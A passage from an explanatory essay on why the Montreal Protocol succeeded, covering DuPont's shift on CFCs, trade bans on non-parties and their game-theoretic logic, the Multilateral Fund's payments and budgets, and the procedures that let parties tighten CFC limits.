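The reversal came so soon after the report that the new findings must have been a large part of the reason. Heckert would have had little reason to refuse the senators if the company had already planned to announce it later that month. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had chosen its direction in 1986 and was now only moving faster. Its managers knew that the findings would bring stricter rules, and its vice-president for external affairs wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit. Falkner adds that the report was inconclusive and did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the 50% cut, as most companies that used CFCs did.

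The dated documents therefore best fit the defensive reading of DuPont's 1986 decision. The prospect of profitable substitutes made that decision easier, and the science largely explains why the second decision came in 1988.

Substitutes turned out to be a smaller business than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, but they switched to water-based cleaning or stopped needing to clean the boards. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European makers of spray cans chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's substitutes. Falkner concludes that the CFC industry never found a solution that benefited both itself and the environment. DuPont could not have known this in 1986, but its position may have been closer to the version of the example with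 sales of 70 million kilograms than to the one with 100 million.

### Suspicion in Europe

When DuPont called for limits, European producers suspected that it had made a breakthrough on substitutes. If it had, a treaty would have let the American company take much of their market. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth.

The suspicion was probably wrong. DuPont had published its findings on possible substitutes in 1980, and in 1986 it said that bringing them to market would take about five years. It repeated that estimate in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Steed told the newspaper that a promising replacement for the electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. He was optimistic about HFC-134a but could not guarantee that it would pass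 its tests. If it failed, DuPont could lose its lead in a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

DuPont's lead in substitutes was small. In 1989 it expected to start commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, only several months before ICI. Jehn writes in a June 2026 blog post that producers changed their minds only after someone had found substitutes. That is true of DuPont only in the sense that it knew which chemicals to try.

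ICI also turned to substitutes after the treaty. When DuPont announced its phase-out in 1988, ICI's Mike Harris played down the news, saying it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear. ICI put most of its effort into HFCs, which contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone the way CFCs do. It added no new capacity for HCFCs, which contain some chlorine but do less damage than CFCs, and it told the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. DuPont and the French company Atochem, which had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, invested in both HFCs and HCFCs.

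### How far governments followed their companies

The American government set out its negotiating position two months after DuPont's announcement, so the company's support may have made that position easier to adopt. But the government called for cuts of up to 95%, while DuPont wanted only to stop emissions from growing. DuPont's interests help explain why the industry did not block a treaty, but not why American officials wanted such a strict one. Those officials also influenced DuPont, which changed its policy partly because it expected them to regulate.

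After 1987, governments' positions moved closer to those of their companies. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted to end HCFCs early, which was consistent with ICI's strategy, while the United States and France, the home countries of DuPont and Atochem, defended them. Falkner describes this as almost a reversal of the roles in the first negotiations. The London meeting in 1990 showed the same pattern. The German producer Hoechst, which earned only 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs, had promised to stop making them by 1995, and the European Community proposed a worldwide end in 1997. DuPont doubted that this was possible, and the United States held out for 2000, which the parties accepted.

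It is hard to tell from this whether producers were leading governments or following them. Hoechst first supported a phase-out in December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut and while Greenpeace was campaigning against the company. Producers also lost some arguments. The parties added methyl chloroform, another solvent, to the list of controlled chemicals at London despite the industry's lobbying. Electronics companies were already replacing such solvents, and the treaty's technical panel had concluded that users could eliminate 90 to 95% of them by 2000.

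## The view that bans on trade with non-parties made joining pay

Most countries had no large CFC producer like DuPont or ICI. They imported CFCs, or refrigerators containing them, so chemical companies' profits cannot explain why they joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives most of the credit to the bans on trade with non-parties, because each new member made staying out more costly for the remaining countries.

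### What the treaty banned

Article 4 of the Protocol contains the trade restrictions. The 1987 wording, in *Article 4* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), has separate rules for the chemicals, products containing them and products made with them. The last column of the table below draws mainly on *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

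| Trade with non-parties | Rule agreed in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Parties ban them within a year of the treaty's entry into force | The ban began in January 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Article 5 countries ban them from 1993 | Amendments extended the ban to all parties |
| Imports of products containing the chemicals | Parties list the products within three years, then ban them within a year | The list took effect in May 1992 |
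| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Parties decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | In 1993 they decided that it was not |

Under the 1987 rules, industrialised countries could keep exporting CFCs to non-parties. But from 1993 those exports counted towards their own consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-party would have left a tonne less for customers at home. Parties also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies or credit for equipment that would help non-parties produce them.

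A country that imported its CFCs could therefore be worse off staying out than joining. Once the main producers had joined, a non-party risked losing its supply altogether, while a member could phase CFCs out in stages.

The list of products covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical spray cans, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and the pre-polymers used to make foam. The parties never drew up lists for the chemicals they added later. The OECD explains that those chemicals were due to be phased out before a trade ban could begin, and that the main producers had already joined the protocol.

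A ban on products made with CFCs would have reached much further. Factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards and to flash-freeze food, but neither product contained any when it was sold. In 1993 the treaty's technical panel reported that inspectors could sometimes find traces, at great expense, but that CFCs used as solvents in electronics would leave nothing to detect. It concluded that the cost of testing far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage", but they asked the panel to keep reviewing the question, so a ban remained possible. Until that decision, electronics exporters had even less assurance that their products would not be banned.

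A non-party can escape the bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the treaty's limits and has supplied the data to prove it. According to the current wording in UNEP's *Article 4*, a country that has ratified the protocol still counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. Many members were therefore non-parties for the newer chemicals, and each amendment put new pressure on them to ratify.

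### How production can move to outsiders

The bans also dealt with leakage, in which restricted production moves to countries that have not accepted the restriction. The treaty's limits on production and consumption already stopped some of it. Suppose a country makes and uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year. If it agrees only to halve production, it can import the other 50 tonnes from a non-party, and the world makes as much as before. If it agrees only to halve consumption, its producers can still make 100 tonnes and export 50, because the treaty's formula for consumption subtracts exports. With both limits, the country has to make less and use less.

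According to the OECD, the negotiators limited both so that no region would gain an unfair commercial advantage. Barrett says that reducing leakage also encourages countries to join, since a member then has less to fear from competitors in countries that haven't joined.

But because the limits counted only bulk chemicals, a company could still move its refrigerator factory to a non-party, fill the refrigerators with unrestricted CFCs and ship them back. The ban on listed products prevented this, but it didn't cover goods made with CFCs that didn't contain them, such as circuit boards. This gap mattered less as more countries joined.

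### The tipping game when a ban hurts both sides

In the tipping game described earlier, members lost nothing by refusing to trade with outsiders, but real trade bans hurt both sides. Suppose there are still ten countries, and a cut still costs the country making it 4 units and benefits every country by 1. Now, for every pair of a member and an outsider, the lost trade also costs each of them 1 unit.

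If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, a country that joins gets *k* + 1 units of benefit, pays 4, and loses 1 for each of the 9 − *k* countries still outside. Its payoff is 2*k* − 12. A country that stays out gets *k* units of benefit and loses *k* units of trade, so its payoff is 0.

| Other countries in the treaty | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it joins | −12 | −6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
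| Payoff if it stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A country does better by staying out if fewer than six others have joined, is indifferent at six, and does better by joining at seven or more. When the ban did not harm members, the point of indifference was three others. Without any ban, joining always leaves a country 3 units worse off, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

A threshold for entry into force removes the risk of being among the first to join. Suppose the treaty binds no one until eight countries have ratified it. Once the eighth ratifies, each of the eight gets 2 units, the ninth gains 4 by joining, and the tenth gains 6. All ten end up joining, so no trade is lost.

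Without the trade ban, the same threshold would not bring in every country. Once eight countries were cutting CFCs, a ninth would get 8 units by staying out and only 5 by joining. Using a fuller model of trade, Barrett (1997) also finds, in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, that credible sanctions can sustain full cooperation if a minimum number of countries must join before the treaty takes effect.

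The Montreal Protocol's threshold included a requirement that members account for two thirds of world consumption. Including market size makes sense because an outsider loses more when the members' markets are larger. As more countries join, the market left among non-parties shrinks and the incentive to join grows, which the OECD calls an "accelerator factor". In a 2019 paper on trade sanctions, Barrett and a co-author say the minimum was set with the tipping point in mind. The treaty gives no reason for the figure, so it is safer to say only that the threshold could have had this effect.

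### Why members would have carried out the threat

In the example, each member loses 1 unit for every country the ban shuts out. When nine countries have joined and the tenth has not, each of the nine would gain 1 unit if they all dropped the ban. The tenth country can work this out, and may expect them to drop it.

Leakage changes this calculation. If trade stayed open, factories in the tenth country could take over some of the production that members had given up, and the damage to the ozone layer would affect every country. Suppose this damage would cost each member 1.5 units. A ban costs each member only 1 unit and prevents that loss, so members want to keep it even if the tenth country never joins. This is Barrett's main explanation of why the Montreal threat was credible. Barrett notes the irony that leakage makes it harder for a country to protect the ozone layer alone, yet gives treaty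 members a motive to enforce the treaty.

The ban also protected companies in member countries from competitors who could still use CFCs freely, which gave many of those companies a reason to support it. A border tax could have offset the competitors' advantage, but Barrett points out that it would not have solved the problem of free riding. A ban also stops non-parties from trading with members.

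*International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006) points out that even when members as a group want to enforce a treaty, each may prefer to leave enforcement to the others, because enforcement is itself a public good. In the example, a member that quietly reopened trade with the tenth country would get its whole unit back, while any extra ozone damage would be spread over everyone. The Montreal Protocol responded to this problem by making the trade ban an obligation of every party, like the limits.

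A harsher ban might seem a better deterrent, but it also costs more to impose. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, derive a formula for the tipping point when outsiders retaliate against sanctions. Applied to the example, a country breaks even by joining when the number of other members is

(*N* − 1)/2 + *g*/(2*t*)

where *N* is the number of countries, *g* is what a country saves by free riding (3 units here) and *t* is the loss to each side when a pair of countries stops trading. The table shows what happens as *t* rises, still assuming that leakage from one outsider would cost each member 1.5 units.

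| Loss to each side (*t*) | Other members needed to break even | Member's net gain from banning trade with one outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.5 |

If the loss is below a third of a unit, joining never pays. But tripling it from 1 to 3 only lowers the tipping point from six to five, and the members would then be better off not carrying out the ban. The tipping point stays above half of the other countries however harsh the sanctions are, so sanctions help only when countries expect most of the others to join. A country that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining expects to lose 3 units by joining, the same as with no ban.

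Barrett's comparison with the Kyoto Protocol shows how a penalty can fail. Under Kyoto's compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could escape the penalty by insisting on a generous one. Parties could also suspend its right to trade emission permits. But if it was a large seller, the suspension would raise the price of permits, and the countries that bought them might refuse to agree to it. Barrett adds that members may weaken a treaty's limits to avoid facing tough penalties.

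### Linking trade to a public good in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the tipping game on 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. In every round, each student handed in a red or a black card. A red card gave 2 tokens to everyone in the group, including the player, while a black card gave 5 tokens to the player alone. A player therefore always earned 3 tokens more by playing black, but the group earned the most if all five played red. Each student also received a fixed number of tokens representing open trade with the other four.

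The groups could vote to link the two. In the linked game, two players earned tokens from trade with each other only if they played the same colour. Trade with one partner was worth 1 token in some groups and 3 in others, which gave these total payoffs:

| Others who play red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trade gains, player chooses red | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Small trade gains, player chooses black | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
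| Large trade gains, player chooses red | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Large trade gains, player chooses black | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

With small gains from trade, a student earned more by playing red only if all four others played it, while with large gains it was enough that at least three others did. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. Students earned 4 cents per token.

Every group first played five rounds without the link. It then voted four times on whether to link, with five more rounds after each vote. Under the "unilateral" rule, a single vote imposed the linked game on everyone, and all players could still choose either card. The "multilateral" rule worked like a treaty with a threshold, so the link took effect only if enough players voted for it (four with small trade gains, three with large ones). Those who had voted for it then had to play red. Twenty groups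 played each of the four combinations of voting rule and trade gains.

| | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Red cards in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trade gains, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Small trade gains, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| Large trade gains, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Large trade gains, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% |

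Before the first vote, between 40% and 46% of the cards were red. Linking usually raised that share, but it could also lower earnings. With small trade gains and the unilateral rule, every group linked at the first vote, and average earnings then fell from 11.3 tokens per round to 10.8. In 15 of the 18 cases where linking failed, groups either kept failing in the linked game or went back to the unlinked one.

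The multilateral rule started slowly because too few players voted for the link. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had never been in the linked game said they expected others to behave much the same in both games. Groups that linked nearly always cooperated. Overall earnings were higher under the multilateral rule than under the unilateral rule when trade gains were small, and about the same when they were large. The other 200 students voted by majority but were free to play either card afterwards. They earned no more than students under the unilateral rule, so the promise to play red seems to have mattered more than the vote.

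These results support Barrett's view that a trade ban needs a threshold for entry into force. They cannot show whether countries would carry out a ban, because the payoff table imposed the trade losses automatically. The players were also identical, whereas the United States and a small importer of refrigerators had very different amounts at stake.

### Trade law and fairness

The bans seem to conflict with world trade rules. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that grants an advantage to goods from one member must grant it to the same goods from all the others, and it generally may not ban imports. Suppose two countries sell methyl chloroform and only one has accepted the treaty's limits on it. A party to those limits can import it only from the country that has accepted them, even if both sellers belong to the World Trade Organization, which administers GATT.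 Barrett thinks it "pretty obvious" that this breaks the rule against discrimination.

The OECD is more cautious, because GATT also has general exceptions, including one for measures to protect human health. The exemption for non-parties that comply also helps the treaty's case, because it ties the ban to what a country does rather than whether it has signed. The parties also rejected the ban on goods made with CFCs, which avoided a dispute over whether a country may treat identical products differently because of how they were made.

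No dispute over the bans had arisen by 1997, when only 24 countries, with a combined population of about 120 million, were outside the protocol. None was a significant producer or consumer. This shows that the bans were politically acceptable, but it does not settle whether they were legal.

A trade ban can be legal and still be unfair. Barrett asks who has the right to decide what a country owes the rest of the world and how to punish it for refusing. A poor country that had used few CFCs might have had little to gain from strict limits, and a threat to its trade could look like bullying by the countries that had caused the problem. Barrett warns that harsh sanctions used to enforce an unfair treaty could provoke retaliation or a trade war. He defends the Montreal Protocol's sanctions on the grounds that richer parties offered to pay developing countries' costs, so the countries threatened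 were those that refused a reasonable offer.

### Judging a threat that hardly anyone tested

The ban on importing CFCs from non-parties took effect in January 1990, when China and India had not yet joined the protocol. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, therefore overstates the legal position in describing the sanctions as "so credible, in fact, that they never had to be used". The claim holds better if it means that the parties never had to cut off a major country's trade for long.

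His argument is also hard to test, because a threat goes unused whether countries join because of it or for other reasons. The effect of a threat is easier to see in a trade dispute that Barrett describes. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. His decision closely followed a specific threat with a deadline, whereas a country considering the Montreal Protocol had several reasons to join at once.

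The OECD lists some of the other incentives to join: public concern about the ozone layer, financial and technical help, later deadlines for developing countries, and signals from large companies that they were abandoning CFCs. It concludes that nobody can separate the effects of these incentives from the effect of the trade bans. Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the bans in 1996, was more confident that they had helped significantly to attract members. In the OECD's account, the two main incentives worked together. Financial help was critical in bringing in India and China, and once those two had joined, the trade bans made joining the best choice for practically every other country.

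## The view that payments and later deadlines brought in developing countries

A trade ban makes it costly to stay out of a treaty, but it doesn't make the treaty's cuts cheaper. To many developing countries in the late 1980s, giving up CFCs looked like a bad deal. Writers who credit payments with the protocol's success argue that richer countries had to improve that deal, which they did by giving poorer countries ten extra years to make the cuts and later by setting up a fund to cover their costs.

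### Why the cuts looked like a bad bargain

Developing countries had used few CFCs. Americans each used more than a kilogram a year in the mid-1980s, well above the 0.3-kilogram ceiling for Article 5 countries. But demand was about to grow quickly, because millions of families would soon be able to afford a refrigerator. If use in China and India grew fivefold by 2000, as the EPA assumed, a limit of half the 1986 level would have allowed them only a tenth of what they would otherwise have used.

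Developing countries would also have to buy the more expensive substitutes from a few foreign companies. Factories would need new equipment, and repair shops would still have to service the old refrigerators.

The benefits of protecting the ozone layer looked smaller to developing countries than to Americans, because dark skin gives considerable protection against skin cancer and the tropics lose the least ozone. Developing countries still stood to gain, since ultraviolet light also causes cataracts and damages crops, but many of the benefits were decades away. A government short of money for clinics and roads had reason to discount them heavily.

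### Ten extra years

Because of the ten-year delay, the London decision to end CFCs by 2000 gave developing countries until 2010. In that time substitutes could become cheaper, and some of the old equipment would wear out anyway.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) notes that the grace period allowed developing countries to increase their use before they took on commitments. By 1990, China and India had about two billion people between them. At just under 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have used almost 600,000 tonnes a year, about half of world use in the mid-1980s, and still kept the grace period.

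The rules even gave a country some reason to use more from 1995 to 1997. Its later limits depended on its average use in those years, up to a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, so using an extra tonne then could raise them.

A later deadline also only postpones the cost of complying. China and India did not sign in 1987 even with the later deadline, and the parties added payments to developing countries at the London meeting in 1990.

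### The fund agreed in London

The Interim Multilateral Fund began on 1 January 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and became permanent two years later. Richer parties contribute according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues. The money pays for projects such as closing CFC plants, converting factories to other chemicals, setting up national ozone offices, and training technicians and customs officers.

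The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $500,000 on replacing old machines anyway. Its incremental capital cost is $1.5 million. If the new refrigerant also makes each refrigerator more expensive to produce, the Fund can count that expense for a limited period, and it subtracts any savings.

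The costs have to be "agreed" because a company or government could easily exaggerate them. An Executive Committee decides, with seven members from Article 5 countries and seven from the others. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the committee tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all 14 members vote, it needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of either group can block a project.

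Donors usually have more control over aid than they had over the Multilateral Fund, where rich and poor countries had equal voting power. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 case study, describes this as an almost revolutionary precedent in relations between the two groups. The donors did not want the Fund to set a precedent, and the London Amendment says that it is without prejudice to arrangements for other environmental problems.

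The amendment also ties developing countries' obligations to those of donors, which gives recipients some protection if donors fail to pay. If a developing country has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because it has received too little help, it may notify the Secretariat. The parties must then consider what to do, and in the meantime they cannot start proceedings against the country for breaking its limits.

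### The size of the first budget

Documents differ on the Multilateral Fund's total for 1991 to 1993. The terms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* set the Fund at $160 million, which could rise by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The Fund also lists $160 million as its first budget. But the Secretariat's *Annex IX*, which records spending allocated up to 18 June 1991, shows income of $53.33 million for the first year and $73.33 million for each of the next two, or $200 million in all.

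The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, a later note on unpaid contributions, implies a third total of about $240 million. Donors still owed $29.5 million for 1991 to 1993, which was 12.3% of what they had agreed to pay.

These totals are consistent with the donors adding the extra $80 million in two equal parts of $40 million, which would have raised the total first to $200 million and then to $240 million. Part of the first budget certainly depended on new members. The terms do not name China or India, but these were by far the largest countries still outside the Protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, which suggests that the donors had these two countries in mind.

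The note also shows that donors did not always pay what they had promised. They still owed 22% of the money agreed for 1991 to 1996. More than half of this was for 1996, and the Fund expected to receive most of that. But it expected only $1.4 million of the $64.7 million outstanding from earlier years.

### How the two sides could split the gains

A payment can bring in a developing country if the donors value its cuts at more than the country loses by making them. In an invented example, giving up CFCs would cost the country $100 million, and its own people would gain $30 million from the healthier ozone layer, so it would need at least $70 million to agree. If its cuts are worth $400 million to the donors, any payment between $70 million and $400 million leaves both sides better off, and together they gain $330 million.

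| Payment ($ million) | Country's net gain | Donors' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (the least it would accept) | 0 | 330 |
| 100 (its full extra cost) | 30 | 300 |
| 235 (equal split) | 165 | 165 |
| 400 (the most they would pay) | 330 | 0 |

The Fund's rule corresponds to the second row. When the Fund pays the full extra cost, the country keeps the benefit to its own people but gets only 9% of the joint gain.

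Heister (1993), in *Who will win the ozone game?*, argues that developing countries had a relatively strong bargaining position and did not exploit it. He considers a situation where states act separately and nobody believes a threat or promise that would not be worth carrying out when the time came. He compares this with a hypothetical negotiation that ends in the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the example, money can pass freely between them, so this solution splits the gains equally, with a payment of $235 million.

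The example probably exaggerates how much developing countries could have demanded. A donor government will pay no more than its legislature approves, which may be far less than what the cuts are worth to its citizens. The American government at first opposed any new fund and dropped its opposition only shortly before the London meeting.

Trade bans weakened the developing countries' position further. If staying out would cost the country $40 million in lost trade, it would accept as little as $30 million, and the equal split falls to $215 million. If staying out would cost more than $70 million, it would join without any payment. Threats and payments can therefore substitute for each other, but threats are less fair, because a country that joins only to escape a trade ban may end up worse off than with no treaty.

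Donors also cannot see the lowest payment a country would accept. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* models a related problem in which each country knows its own risks better than the others do. If the contracts are designed well, the one a country accepts reveals something about its risk, and the agreement can exclude the riskiest countries. The Fund instead relies on reviewing each project's costs, and it has aimed to include every country.

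### Whether the grace period made the treaty unstable

Heister also regards the ten-year delay as a cause of instability. In the invented example, the country could join in 1990, keep building factories that use CFCs, and find in 2000 that converting them would cost $250 million instead of $100 million. If the donors offered only the original $100 million, complying would leave it $120 million worse off. It would then do better to leave, unless leaving would cost it at least $120 million in trade.

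If the Fund pays the whole $250 million, the country again gains $30 million by complying. The donors still gain $150 million, but they may resent paying for factories that the country built after joining. The Executive Committee limited this problem in 1995 by deciding not to pay for converting capacity installed after July of that year. Cheaper substitutes also helped. The instability Heister warned of did not break up the treaty, although a fund with a fixed budget and no control over new factories might have had more trouble.

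### When payments reward pollution

Paying companies to stop polluting can encourage them to pollute so that they can be paid to stop. The best-known case involved HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries could buy these credits to help meet their own targets.

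The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a factory produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste for every 100 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22. If credits sell for €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, destroying the 3 tonnes earns €351,000. If HCFC-22 sells for €1,500 a tonne, the 100 tonnes bring in €150,000. The waste is worth more than twice as much as the product, and burning it costs very little.

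A factory in this position has reason to make more HCFC-22 than its customers need, and no reason to cut the waste the process produces. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, so credits under one treaty were subsidising production that another treaty was meant to end. The mechanism's rules limited the credits to existing factories and capped how much waste could count, but critics still found signs that some factories were adjusting their output to earn more. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

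The problem came from paying a market price for each tonne destroyed when destroying it cost a small fraction of that price. The Multilateral Fund pays extra costs, so a company cannot make a large profit by first creating more waste. The company could still have reason to delay converting a factory until someone else pays. A document the Ozone Secretariat prepared for the 2025 meeting of the parties addresses this in its terms for a later round of conversions, from HFCs to gases that do less harm to the climate. Companies that had switched to HFCs at their own expense would be eligible for money. So would companies that had already switched to HFCs while phasing out CFCs or HCFCs, so the Fund could pay to convert the same factory twice.

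Countries that have accepted the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the protocol to HFCs, must now destroy HFC-23 by-product as far as practicable. It is harder to check whether they do. According to EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, Argentina, China, India and Mexico reported generating 2,919 tonnes in 2024. China reported releasing about 938 tonnes, and EIA found it surprising that the other three reported releasing none. In November 2026 the parties discussed the gap between reported emissions and what scientists observe in the atmosphere. The Ozone Secretariat says they encouraged countries to share measurements and asked for more analysis.

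### Can donors keep paying?

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, puts the American share of funding since 1991 at roughly a quarter, which would be about $1.1 billion. The EPA had estimated that other countries' cuts were worth $2.2 trillion to Americans. That figure includes cuts by rich countries, but even if developing countries accounted for only a hundredth of it, their cuts would be worth $22 billion to Americans, about 20 times the American contribution.

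In 2025 the Trump administration nevertheless proposed to cancel American funding for the protocol, as part of a package to take back $437 million that Congress had already approved for international organisations. Businesses defended the payments. Kevin Fay, who had led the CFC industry's lobby group in 1986, told Schonhardt that American support for the international process promotes American technology and jobs. A former Senate aide said that the Fund creates markets for American products in developing countries. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking (2026)* reports that Congress has since halted contributions to the Fund. It describes the expected effects of American policy on the wider treaty system as "likely significant but not fatal".

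The United States remained a party and kept arguing about how much money the Fund needed. In May 2026 the treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that American delegates called the panel's scenarios "maximalist" at a meeting that July. Canada, Japan and the European Union also wanted the panel to base its calculations on countries' actual consumption instead of the maximum they were allowed. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon said needs were growing and the Fund should meet them in full.

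By November the panel had lowered its estimate of the need to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money and $335 million was left over from earlier. The total is between 41% and 57% of the estimated need and well below the previous three-year budget of just under $1 billion. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the amount did not reflect developing countries' real needs.

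The leftover sum gives the donors' complaint some support. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) lists 286 project approvals that year, worth $138.2 million. At that pace, $695 million would last about five years. But the pace may have to rise, because developing countries must phase out almost all HCFCs by 2030 while also cutting HFCs. Low spending can also mean that a country needs the money but is not ready to use it.

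The new budget is poor evidence about whether payments worked for CFCs, because developing countries had to end their use of CFCs by 2010 and most of the money now goes to replacing HCFCs and HFCs. A factory that has changed its equipment is also unlikely to change back when donors stop paying, so payments for CFCs had to last only until the conversions were complete. Payments would have to last much longer if countries were giving up something they could take up again at any time.

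The early results of the HFC programme also do not settle whether it can manage without American money. The Fund has spent $295.6 million on the programme over ten years, according to the Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, two years before the administration proposed its cut.

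Paying into a fund is itself a public good for the donors, since each benefits from the others' contributions. In the bargaining example, suppose one donor provides a quarter of the $100 million payment and then stops. The other donors still provide $75 million, which is more than the $70 million the country needs. If donors responsible for another tenth of the original payment also stop, only $65 million remains and the country would rather stay out. One large donor can therefore leave without the arrangement failing, but the arrangement is then more likely to fail if others leave. A trade ban lets contributions fall further before the country stays out, because it will accept a smaller payment.

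The next budget, for 2030 to 2032, may be harder to fund. The panel expects developing countries to need between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion. Unless the Fund has a large unspent balance by then, donors would have to provide about three times as much new money as they did in Kigali to meet that estimate.

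## The view that limits built to be tightened did the work

Trade bans and payments gave countries reasons to join, but the 1987 treaty required only a 50% cut in CFCs, less than the 85% that EPA officials had called for. Several writers therefore give much of the credit to the rules that let the parties tighten the limits as they learned more.

Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that the negotiators meant the treaty to be "a dynamic process" and not a one-time solution. The policy scholar Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, describes the treaty's first decade as the building of an "adaptive regime". In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that the success came from rapid changes to the original limits and the flood of innovations that followed, not from the original limits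 themselves. Victor and Sabel (2022), in *Fixing the Climate*, call the protocol an example of "experimentalist" problem solving, in which governments and companies test solutions and revise their plans based on the results.

### How the parties change a limit

Article 6 requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must appoint panels of experts at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. The first four panels covered atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. UNEP (1989) summarised their findings for a working group in Nairobi, ten months before governments met in London to decide on new limits. The parties then merged the technology and economics panels. According to the Secretariat's *Assessment Panels*, the merged panel also reports every year on alternatives to the controlled chemicals.

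The parties can respond to a review with an "adjustment", which changes the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The current text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the procedure. The Secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

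Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed two thirds of the votes, and the parties in favor had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. This gave the largest users a veto. The London Amendment, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced the consumption test with two majorities, one among Article 5 countries and one among the rest. If 100 Article 5 countries and 50 others vote, a proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 51 from the first group and 26 from the second.

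Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustments for CFCs and halons took effect for all parties on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The London Amendment, which covered methyl chloroform and other chemicals, took effect 17 months later, and in 1997 it still did not bind 47 of the 163 parties.

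### From half to zero

The limits on CFCs for industrialised countries changed as follows:

| Meeting | Limits, as a share of 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

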